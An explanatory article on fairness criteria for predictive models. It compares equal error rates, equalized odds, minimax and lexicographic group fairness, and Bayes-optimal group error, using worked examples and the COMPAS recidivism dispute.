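# Minimax group fairness and equal error rates: judging a predictive model by each group's best achievable error

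## What is the lowest error a model can reach on a group?

Group fairness research in machine learning studies how a predictive model's mistakes fall on different groups of people. A predictive model uses what is on record about a person, such as past loans, test results or prior arrests, to guess something not yet known, such as whether the person will repay, has a disease, or will be arrested again. These guesses can be wrong more often for one group than for another, and researchers disagree about what a developer should do then. Some would require equal error rates. Others favor minimax group fairness, which makes the largest group error as small as possible. A related rule compares each group's error with the lowest error that the group's own data allow, and it can select a different model than the minimax rule does.

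The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) then showed that any score whose high-risk labels are equally reliable for both groups must have some gap in error rates, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. We therefore can't tell from an error gap alone whether the model is at fault, without also knowing the lowest error that any model could have reached on each group.

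### Features, labels and kinds of error

The recorded facts about a person are the features, $X$. The outcome to predict is the label, $Y$, which is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), and $A$ is the person's group. "Positive" carries no praise: in the COMPAS case it means reoffending. A model $h$ turns features into a prediction of 0 or 1, and its error on group $a$ is the share of that group it gets wrong:

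$$\mathrm{err}_a(h) = P(h(X) \neq Y \mid A = a).$$

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) uses the average loss over a group's members, which is slightly more general than the error rate. A loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for a prediction that misses the label. If the penalty is 1 for every mistake, the average loss equals the error rate.

Mistakes come in two kinds, and often they hurt different people. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the model predicts to be positive. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom it predicts to be negative:

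$$\mathrm{FPR}_a(h) = P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=0, A=a), \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_a(h) = P(h(X)=0 \mid Y=1, A=a).$$

A group's base rate, $p_a = P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$, is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. It ties the other numbers together:

$$\mathrm{err}_a(h) = (1-p_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a(h) + p_a\,\mathrm{FNR}_a(h).$$

Of these rates, only the overall error has an interesting minimum. A model that predicts "negative" for everybody has a false positive rate of zero in every group, as Diana and colleagues point out, but it misses every positive case. It also makes sense to look for the minimum of a fixed mixture of the false positive and false negative rates.

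Many models return a score $R$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The score is calibrated within groups if people can read it as a probability in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r.$$

Calibration requires, for instance, that 80% of the members of either group with a score of 0.8 turn out positive. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to everybody, which is calibrated within both groups if they share a base rate of 0.5. Such a score is useless for telling one person from another. The best possible predictor is always calibrated, but so are some predictors that are much worse.

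### The floor under the error

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates the best possible predictor with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes across the whole population predicts the majority sex at each ring count, which is male for eight rings or fewer and female for nine or more. This rule still makes many mistakes, because the two sexes are nearly equal in number at most ring counts. No rule based only on ring count can do better, because it can't distinguish between two abalones with the same number of rings.

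The general argument goes the same way, one feature value at a time. Let $\eta_a(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$ be the chance of a positive outcome for members of group $a$ with features $x$. Predicting 1 for them is wrong with probability $1-\eta_a(x)$, and predicting 0 is wrong with probability $\eta_a(x)$. A model might also toss a coin and predict 1 with probability $q$. Its error is then $q(1-\eta_a(x)) + (1-q)\,\eta_a(x)$, which always lies between the other two values, so randomness does not help. The least error at $x$ is the smaller of $\eta_a(x)$ and $1-\eta_a(x)$. Since a model may choose its answer at each $x$ separately, the lowest error on the whole group is the average of these minima:

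$$\mathrm{err}^*_a = E\big[\min\{\eta_a(X),\, 1-\eta_a(X)\} \mid A=a\big].$$

This is the group's Bayes-optimal error. It does not depend on the training set or the learning algorithm. More examples would let a developer estimate $\eta_a$ more exactly but would not change it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, call this part of the error noise and suggest thinking of it as the effect of unmeasured variables. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, since the outcome may be perfectly predictable for someone with better information. But a developer who has only these features cannot get below this error. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, describe using it both as a benchmark for trained models and as a check for overfitting, where a model has learned chance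 patterns in its training data.

### Two groups with the same base rate

In a small example, groups A and B have one binary feature $x$, such as a yes/no entry in a person's file, and half of each group has each value. In group A, the chance of a positive outcome is 0.1 at $x=0$ and 0.9 at $x=1$. In group B, it is 0.3 at $x=0$ and 0.7 at $x=1$. The obvious rule is to predict a positive outcome when $x=1$ and a negative one when $x=0$. The counts for 1,000 people in each group are as follows.

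| Group | $x$ | People | Positive outcomes | Mistakes of "predict $x$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 1 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 1 | 500 | 350 | 150 |

The rule makes 100 mistakes in group A and 300 in group B, so its errors are 0.10 and 0.30. Its false positive rates are also 0.10 and 0.30, because it wrongly flags 50 of the 500 people with a negative outcome in A and 150 of the 500 in B.

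Could some other use of $x$ do better for B? Any model that sees only $x$, coin-tossing included, comes down to two numbers: the probability $q_0$ of predicting 1 at $x=0$ and the probability $q_1$ of predicting 1 at $x=1$. Working out the errors gives

$$\mathrm{err}_A = 0.5 + 0.4\,(q_0 - q_1), \qquad \mathrm{err}_B = 0.5 + 0.2\,(q_0 - q_1).$$

Both errors are smallest when $q_0=0$ and $q_1=1$, the rule "predict $x$". They also rise and fall together, so a developer cannot lower one by raising the other. A developer could make them equal only by raising A's error. Lowering B's error further would require information that $x$ does not carry, such as corrections to B's records.

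Differences in base rates, which play a large part in the COMPAS dispute, play none here. Both groups have a base rate of 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9 in A and of 0.3 and 0.7 in B. An identity from Chouldechova shows where the gap comes from instead. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that turn out correct:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

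With $p=0.5$, the first factor is 1 in both groups. In A, a positive prediction is right 90% of the time and the false negative rate is 0.10, so the false positive rate is $(0.1/0.9)\times 0.9 = 0.10$. In B, the same calculation gives $(0.3/0.7)\times 0.7 = 0.30$. The whole gap comes from how well $x$ separates positive from negative cases within each group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same pattern in terms of risk distributions, meaning the distribution of individual chances $\eta_a(x)$ across a group. The mean of this distribution is the base rate, whatever features the developer chooses. The more informative those features are, the further the chances spread from the mean towards 0 and 1. Groups A and B have the same mean but different spreads, so their error rates differ even under the best available rule.

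### The model class and excess error

The Bayes-optimal error assumes a model that is free to give any answer at any $x$. In practice training searches a model class $H$, for example all linear models, and the class may not contain the ideal rule. The group optimum is the lowest error on the group that any member of the class reaches:

$$\mathrm{opt}_a = \min_{h \in H} \mathrm{err}_a(h).$$

A group's optimum is never lower than its Bayes-optimal error, and the two are equal when the class is rich enough. In the example, the class of all rules on $x$ is rich enough, so the group optima are 0.10 and 0.30. If the class held only "always 0" and "always 1", both optima would be 0.50 and the gap between the groups would disappear. Either constant rule would then count as optimal for group A, even though it makes five times as many mistakes as the best rule on $x$.

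Excess error, which Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call regret, is the distance from the group optimum:

$$\mathrm{excess}_a(h) = \mathrm{err}_a(h) - \mathrm{opt}_a.$$

A group's error therefore has three parts: the Bayes-optimal error, which the features fix; the difference between the group optimum and the Bayes-optimal error, which comes from the limits of the class; and the model's excess error over the group optimum. Under "predict $x$", group B's error of 0.30 is all Bayes-optimal error. If the class contained only constant rules, B's error would be 0.50, of which 0.20 would come from the limits of the class. Excess error is zero in both cases, so a low excess error is reassuring only if the class contains a good model for the group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*,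 warn that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate against a group could exploit this by choosing a class that contains only bad models for it.

Definitions also differ in how they treat small groups. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, weights each group's excess error by the group's share of the population. If the weighted excess error is guaranteed to be at most 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the population can still have an excess error of up to 0.20. The formula above has no such weight, so it treats small and large groups the same.

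### Does the model know the group?

The chance $\eta_a(x)$ depends on the group as well as the features, but a deployed model may not have access to the group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish two ideal predictors: the best score using the features alone, $E[Y \mid X]$, and the best score using both the features and the group, $E[Y \mid X, A]$. The two are equal when the group adds no information about the outcome beyond the features.

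Knowing a person's group often adds predictive information. COMPAS scores ignore gender, but in the Florida data that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* examines, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A court that ignores gender when reading the score will overstate women's risk.

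In the two-group example, knowing the group improves scores but not yes/no predictions. If A and B are equally large, the best score from $x$ alone is 0.2 at $x=0$ and 0.8 at $x=1$. These scores are correct for the pooled population, but the true chances are 0.1 and 0.9 in group A and 0.3 and 0.7 in group B. The pooled score therefore has a squared error of 0.10 on group A, where 0.09 was possible, and 0.22 on group B, where 0.21 was possible. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that, in general, a group's squared error is its own minimum plus the average squared distance between the score used and the group's true chances. For yes/no predictions, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are all below one half, so the best answer at $x=0$ is "no" with or without knowledge of the group, and by symmetry it is "yes" at $x=1$. Adding group membership to the features would therefore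 leave the error rates at 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B.

Each group's optimum is the error of the best model for that group alone, and on other data there may be no single model that reaches both. Rothblum and Yona give an example in which a straight boundary separates each group's outcomes almost perfectly, but the two groups need different boundaries, so no single straight boundary works for both. Separate models would solve this problem in principle. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with full knowledge of the data distribution, giving each group its own optimal model never leaves any group worse off than a shared model would. With limited samples, separate models can leave a group worse off, because the smaller group's model may overfit.

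### Three demands on a model

The equal-error requirement is that a chosen error rate be the same in every group, for example $\mathrm{err}_A(h) = \mathrm{err}_B(h)$. Minimax group fairness requires the model in the class whose largest group error, $\max_a \mathrm{err}_a(h)$, is smallest. Minimax regret requires the largest excess over a group's lowest achievable error, $\max_a\,[\mathrm{err}_a(h) - \mathrm{opt}_a]$, to be as small as possible. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) presents it alongside the minimax rule as a separate principle.

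## Why require equal error rates?

The case for equal error rates starts with the harm a model's mistakes do to people. A defendant who would not have reoffended but stays in jail because of a high risk score does not benefit from the model's accuracy on other people. If this kind of mistake is twice as common for one race as for another, many people see an injustice, however accurate the model is on average.

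### The complaint about COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how its reporters looked for such a disparity. They used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores to later criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted any score above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

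| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: low risk / higher risk | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| Reoffended: low risk / higher risk | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Overall error | 36.2% | 33.0% |

A court that looked only at overall error would find little to object to, because the disparity is in the kind of error. The score's errors mostly overstated risk for black defendants and mostly understated it for white defendants.

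Chouldechova uses a hypothetical sentencing policy to show how a gap in false positive rates could affect defendants. Suppose a court gives every defendant rated low-risk the minimum penalty and every defendant rated high-risk the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts.

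*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters assembled their two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it hardly affects the complaint. The group base rates of 51% and 39% come from the same data and are probably too high.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

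Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this kind of complaint into a general requirement. A model satisfies equalized odds if both of its error rates are the same in every group:

$$\mathrm{FPR}_A = \mathrm{FPR}_B \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{FNR}_A = \mathrm{FNR}_B.$$

Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction not depend on the group. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition, for cases where a positive outcome earns a benefit. In lending, where "positive" means repaying, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. It does not require this for people who would default.

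Hardt and colleagues argued against an older proposal, demographic parity, which requires a lender to accept the same share of applicants from each group. A lender could meet that requirement by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between groups, whereas equalized odds always allows one, because its error rates are zero in every group.

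### How developers enforce equality

Equal opportunity is fairly easy to enforce. The developer takes an existing score and adjusts a separate cutoff for each group until the same share of good borrowers qualifies in both.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups' cutoffs have to equalize two rates at once. Each cutoff yields a false positive rate and a true positive rate (the share of positive people the model correctly predicts to be positive). Plotting these pairs gives the group's ROC curve. The curves of two groups may meet only at their ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues therefore randomise some decisions. Each group gets two cutoffs: applicants above the upper one always qualify, applicants below the lower one never do, and a lottery decides the rest. Mixing cutoffs this way can bring a well-predicted group down to the curve of a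 badly predicted one, but it can't lift the badly predicted group above its own curve, so the group that is hardest to predict limits how accurate the predictions can be for every group.

In the earlier example, the error rates are 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B. B's rates are already as low as they can be with the available data, so the way to reach equalized odds that adds the fewest errors is to reverse a random quarter of the predictions for A. This raises A's error to $0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.30$. The model now makes 300 mistakes per 1,000 people in A instead of 100, and still makes 300 in B. Harming one group without helping the other is called levelling down, and it is an objection in its own right to requiring equal error rates.

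Matching only the false positive rate could leave B worse off. A developer could lower B's rate to 0.10 by acting on only a random third of the model's positive predictions for B. Per 1,000 members of B, the number wrongly flagged would fall from 150 to 50, but missed positives would rise from 150 to about 383, increasing total mistakes from 300 to about 433.

Developers can also penalise or forbid unequal error rates during training, or alter the data beforehand. Many researchers assumed that these methods must work better than a correction made after training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, most of them from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. On each census dataset they trained 1,000 models, using four standard learning methods alone and combined with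 five fairness methods.

Earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers required the cutoff method to equalize error rates exactly while allowing its competitors a small gap, and they often started the competing methods from different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt addressed the second flaw with what they call unprocessing. They reset the group cutoffs of a model trained for fairness to maximize accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after this step, regardless of fairness, and adjusted its group cutoffs to allow a larger or smaller gap in error rates. At every gap size, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others.

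That result agrees with a theorem from the 2016 paper: if a score is close to the best possible, the best equalized-odds predictor derived from it is close to the best any method could produce. Scores on tabular data probably are close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where this is less certain. They also take no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates. The winning method requires the decision maker to know each person's group and apply different cutoffs to different groups, which the critics dislike.

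### Who pays for poor prediction?

Hardt and colleagues' most distinctive argument for accepting the extra errors concerns incentives. A lender that cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones in a small group will turn many good ones away. Those borrowers bear the loss, but only the lender can improve the predictions, and the group may be too small to be worth the effort. Equalized odds shifts the loss to the lender, who then has a reason to look for better features.

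The incentive can be strong. Suppose group A has 1,000 members and group B has 100, with errors of 0.10 and 0.30 as before, and a new data source would cut both of B's error rates to 0.20. Under ordinary training, this prevents 10 mistakes, which may not justify the expense. Under equalized odds, the decision maker starts with an error of 0.30 in both groups, or 330 mistakes in all. The new data would allow an error of 0.20 in both, or 220 mistakes, so they would prevent 110 mistakes instead of 10.

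Hardt and colleagues estimated the size of the pressure using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They considered a lender who profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared the lender's profit under several rules with the most it could make by setting cutoffs freely for each race.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for all races | 99.3% |
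| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A lender bound by equalized odds would thus give up a fifth of its profit until it found better predictors. The calculation measures the lender's incentive to find them, but not whether lenders would respond by collecting data. Hardt and colleagues note that borrowers would also bear some of the burden, because equalized odds makes lending more cautious and good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan. They recommend investing in better features and data first, and adjusting the predictions only when that is no longer an option.

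### The balance between two kinds of error

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a different kind of equality, error ratio parity, which compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In the COMPAS data this ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

Institutions weigh false positives and false negatives differently for different purposes. Airport security accepts many needless searches in order to miss very few terrorists. Criminal courts do the opposite, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An institution can express such a policy as the level of confidence it needs before acting, or as a ratio between the two errors. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a likelihood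 above one half to convict black defendants would clearly be racial discrimination. Hellman argues that applying different error ratios to the two races is the same wrong in another form.

Hellman then limits her claim, because Blackstone's ratio applies to people against whom there is a given amount of evidence, whereas a group's error rates combine people with strong evidence against them and people with hardly any. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, a fair court would produce a very different ratio than it does with well-founded arrests. Unequal ratios therefore don't establish a double standard. When a group has a history of mistreatment, Hellman takes them as a reason to check whether the data are wrong, for instance because police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, and to spend money on better data. Even accurate data may perpetuate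 an old injustice. If inferior schools led more black children to leave early, a score that counts their lack of schooling against them disadvantages them a second time.

A model can satisfy error ratio parity and still violate equalized odds. In the two-group example, the ratio is 1 in each group, but the model makes three times as many errors of each kind on members of B as on members of A.

### The conflict with predictive value

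Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. The table above supports this, with positive predictive values of 63% and 59%. Chouldechova gave a short proof that a label that is equally reliable for two groups cannot have equal error rates when their base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect.

In a group with base rate $p$, true positives make up a share $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of all members, and false positives a share $(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. Since PPV is the correct share of positive predictions, the ratio of false to true positives must be $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$:

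$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})} = \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}.$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity from the two-group example, $\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR})$.

Two groups with the same PPV and false negative rate will have different false positive rates if their base rates differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the model finds 350 of the 500 positive people. These are 70% of its positive predictions, so it also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 negative people, a false positive rate of 0.30. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, it finds 210 of the 300 positive people and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 negative people, a false positive rate of about 0.13. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer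 would have to let the PPVs or the false negative rates differ.

Applied to ProPublica's counts, the identity also splits the COMPAS gap into three factors. The false positive rate for black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies the ratio by 1.63, and the larger share of black reoffenders whom the score flagged multiplies it by 1.38. The label was slightly more reliable for black defendants, which lowers the ratio by a factor of 0.85. A different cutoff would not have removed the problem, since Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at 7 as well as at 4. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for scores. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated within groups cannot have equal averages across groups for both truly positive and truly negative people.

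The mathematics does not determine which condition to give up. Hellman would give less weight to predictive value, because it concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness concerns how to treat them. For example, a doctor may be unsure whether a baby has caught rabies from a bat and still know what to do. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, replies that unreliable scores lead directly to unequal treatment. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for black defendants, and judges, unaware of this, detained everyone with an 8. Black defendants with that score would face a 40% risk of needless detention, compared with 20% for white defendants, just as if the judges had openly set a lower bar for detaining black defendants.

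Long's example is convincing for decisions that follow a score mechanically. But in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that nobody regards a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and doubts that algorithms call for a different standard.

### People far from the cutoff

Differences in base rates are only part of the trouble. A decision maker who weighs the costs of errors will act when a person's risk passes some cutoff. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative $c_{FN}$, and correct decisions cost nothing, the best cutoff is

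$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If the costs are the same in both groups, so is the cutoff. Someone whose risk is at the cutoff is a marginal case, and on this view fairness means treating marginal cases alike. But an error rate is an average over everyone, including people whose risk is far from the cutoff, so two groups can have the same cutoff but different error rates, as A and B do. This is the problem of infra-marginality, which Corbett-Davies and Goel brought into the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They conclude that a disparity in error rates is a poor test of whether a model or its data is flawed.

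Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrates the point with coins. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm makes 3 false positives and 1 false negative in room A, and 4 of each in room B. Room A therefore has a false positive rate of 0.30, a false negative rate of 0.10 and an overall error rate of 0.20, while all three rates are 0.40 in room B.

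This algorithm is not unfair to the people in room B. It ignores the room, uses the only relevant information, and predicts as well as any rule could. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. The algorithm also violates error ratio parity and equal predictive value, since a prediction of heads is right three times in four in room A and three times in five in room B. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the argument rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary conditions of fairness.

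The example shows that fairness does not strictly require equal error rates, but it is weaker against the incentive argument. A coin's label states its exact chance, so nobody could predict room B better by collecting more data, whereas a lender can often learn more about a badly documented borrower. Hedden extends the argument to predictions of real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, by again assigning people to rooms at random. But random assignment also guarantees that group membership does not affect the quality of anyone's records. Hedden accepts that race and gender differ from rooms in such ways, and that unequal error rates may still be some evidence of unfairness.

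Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, had made a similar point. In one case they describe, repayment depends only on wealth, which is correlated with race, and the best score is wealth itself. In another, the best score combines a neutral feature with the person's race, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. Most people would judge the two scores very differently. Yet the statistics of outcomes, groups and scores can be identical in both cases, so no test that uses only these can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer equalized odds as a way to find problems that deserve scrutiny, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

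### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long goes further and denies that a false positive rate measures anyone's risk of being wronged. In Long's example, a teacher marks papers that deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Section 1 receives 10 Bs, of which 2 are mistaken, and section 2 receives 20, of which 4 are mistaken. The false positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving an A that receive a B, is therefore 10% in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

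A student in section 2 who was wrongly given a B complains that they were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish they were in section 1, because the same teacher would have marked the same paper in the same way. If a group's higher false positive rate gives its members no reason to prefer being in the other group, they have no complaint based on that rate, so there is no unfairness of this kind. Equalising the rates would mean raising grades in section 2 or lowering them in section 1, which seems arbitrary.

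Requiring equal error rates can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a city used COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so some of them would receive nothing while white defendants at the same risk got the money.

Long overstates one step by treating a higher false positive rate as a necessary consequence of a higher base rate. A group with a lower base rate can have a higher false positive rate if the data are less informative about it. Group A in the earlier example has a base rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.10. In a hypothetical third group of 1,000 people, 750 have a 0.3 chance of a positive outcome and 250 have a 0.7 chance. This group's base rate is 0.4, but at a cutoff of one half the model wrongly flags 75 of the 600 people with negative outcomes, a false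 positive rate of 0.125.

Long's claim that nobody has a reason to prefer the other group is much less plausible when the gap in error rates comes from the data. A member of group B with a negative outcome has a 30% risk of being wrongly flagged because B's records contain little information. The risk would be 10% if those records were as informative as A's. If belonging to B makes a person's records poor, that person has a reason to prefer being in A, unlike the student, who takes the same paper to either section. Long could reply that the reason is the poor records, not the error rate that reveals them. But he accepts that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more error than necessary, even when its scores are calibrated.

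## What does minimax group fairness require, and how is such a model found?

People can object to a model that exposes them to more error than necessary. Minimax group fairness addresses this objection by requiring a model whose highest group error is as low as possible within a given model class. The rule does not limit the gap between groups' error rates. It gives a developer no reason to raise one group's error unless this lowers the error of a worse-off group.

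In symbols, a minimax model is

$$h^* \in \arg\min_{h \in H}\ \max_a\ \mathrm{err}_a(h),$$

and the largest group error it leaves is the minimax value, $v$. The idea has a long history in scheduling and fair division. Martinez and colleagues brought it to classification. Soon afterwards Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Convergent Algorithms for (Relaxed) Minimax Fairness*, an early version of *Minimax Group Fairness*, supplied an algorithm with a proof that it converges.

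The proof relies on mixtures of models. For each new person, the developer draws one of several models at random and uses its prediction. The mixture's error on a group is the average of the models' errors on that group, weighted by how often the developer draws each model. Suppose group C makes up 80% of a population and group D 20%, and training can produce only two models, $f$ and $g$.

| Model | Error on C | Error on D | Overall error |
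|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| $g$ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| $f$ a quarter of the time, $g$ otherwise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training picks $f$. The minimax model is the mixture, because drawing $f$ more often would raise D's error above 0.25 and drawing it less often would raise C's. Per 1,000 people, the mixture makes 30 fewer mistakes than $f$ on group D and 120 more on group C. Minimax fairness can therefore add many more mistakes than it prevents, and anyone who counts all mistakes equally will object to it here.

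### No group does worse than under equality

Minimax fairness has one clear advantage over the equal-error requirement. Let $e$ be any model in the class whose error is the same number, $c$, in every group. Its largest group error is then also $c$. Since $h^*$ has the smallest largest error in the class, every group $a$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_a(h^*) \;\le\; \max_b \mathrm{err}_b(h^*) \;\le\; \max_b \mathrm{err}_b(e) \;=\; c.$$

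No group has a higher error under the minimax model than under the equal-error model. If any group's error under the minimax model is below $c$, the minimax model Pareto-dominates the equal-error model, meaning that it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

Martinez and colleagues add that a developer who must equalize error rates can start from the minimax model and worsen its predictions for groups whose error is below $v$ until every group's error is $v$. No equal-error model in the class has a lower error. Diana and colleagues think this procedure "makes plain the deficiencies of equal error solutions", since all it does after finding the minimax model is add mistakes.

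In the example of groups A and B, the minimax model is "predict $x$", with errors of 0.10 and 0.30. The equalised version described earlier gives both groups an error of 0.30 by reversing a quarter of A's predictions, so the developer has to know each person's group. Without that information, the two errors are $0.5 + 0.4(q_0-q_1)$ and $0.5 + 0.2(q_0-q_1)$, which are equal only when $q_0 = q_1$. An equalised model then has to ignore $x$, and both groups have an error of 0.50.

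The proof compares models by a single kind of error, and people may care more about another kind. For instance, a model that matches B's false positive rate to A's wrongly flags fewer members of B but makes more mistakes about them in total. A member of B who fears being wrongly flagged could reasonably prefer that model to the minimax one. The proof also compares only models within the same class. An equal-error model from a richer class, or one with better features, may be better for everybody.

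### Many models can share the minimax value

The equalised model for A and B, with errors of 0.30 and 0.30, is itself a minimax model, because its largest error is also 0.30. The minimax definition alone therefore permits levelling down, though it never requires it. Martinez and colleagues rule this out by considering only models that no other model in the class dominates. Their minimax Pareto fair model is the one among these with the lowest maximum error. For A and B, that model is "predict $x$".

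With three or more groups, several undominated models may remain. Suppose groups P, Q and R make up 10%, 20% and 70% of a population, and every available model has an error of at least 0.30 on P.

| Model | P | Q | R | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Lexicographic | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.165 |
| Levelled down | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

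The Pareto condition removes only the levelled-down model. Diana and colleagues' 2020 paper breaks the remaining tie by overall error, which favors the large group R. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, object that this abandons concern for the disadvantaged as soon as the worst-off group's error is settled. They continue down the list instead: among the minimax models, minimise the second-highest group error, then the third-highest, and so on. If $\mathrm{err}_{(j)}(h)$ is the $j$-th highest group error and $H_0 = H$, the definition is

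$$\gamma_j = \min_{h \in H_{j-1}} \mathrm{err}_{(j)}(h), \qquad H_j = \{h \in H_{j-1} : \mathrm{err}_{(j)}(h) = \gamma_j\}.$$

The first number, $\gamma_1$, is the minimax value. In the table, the lexicographic rule selects the model with a second-highest error of 0.15 over the one with 0.20, although this triples the error of the largest group.

A lexicographic model is always undominated. In *Lexicographic Optimization*, Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) also prove that the solution is unique when the set of achievable results is closed, bounded and convex, so in theory the developer has no ties left to break. This condition holds when the developer can choose any mixture of a finite set of models.

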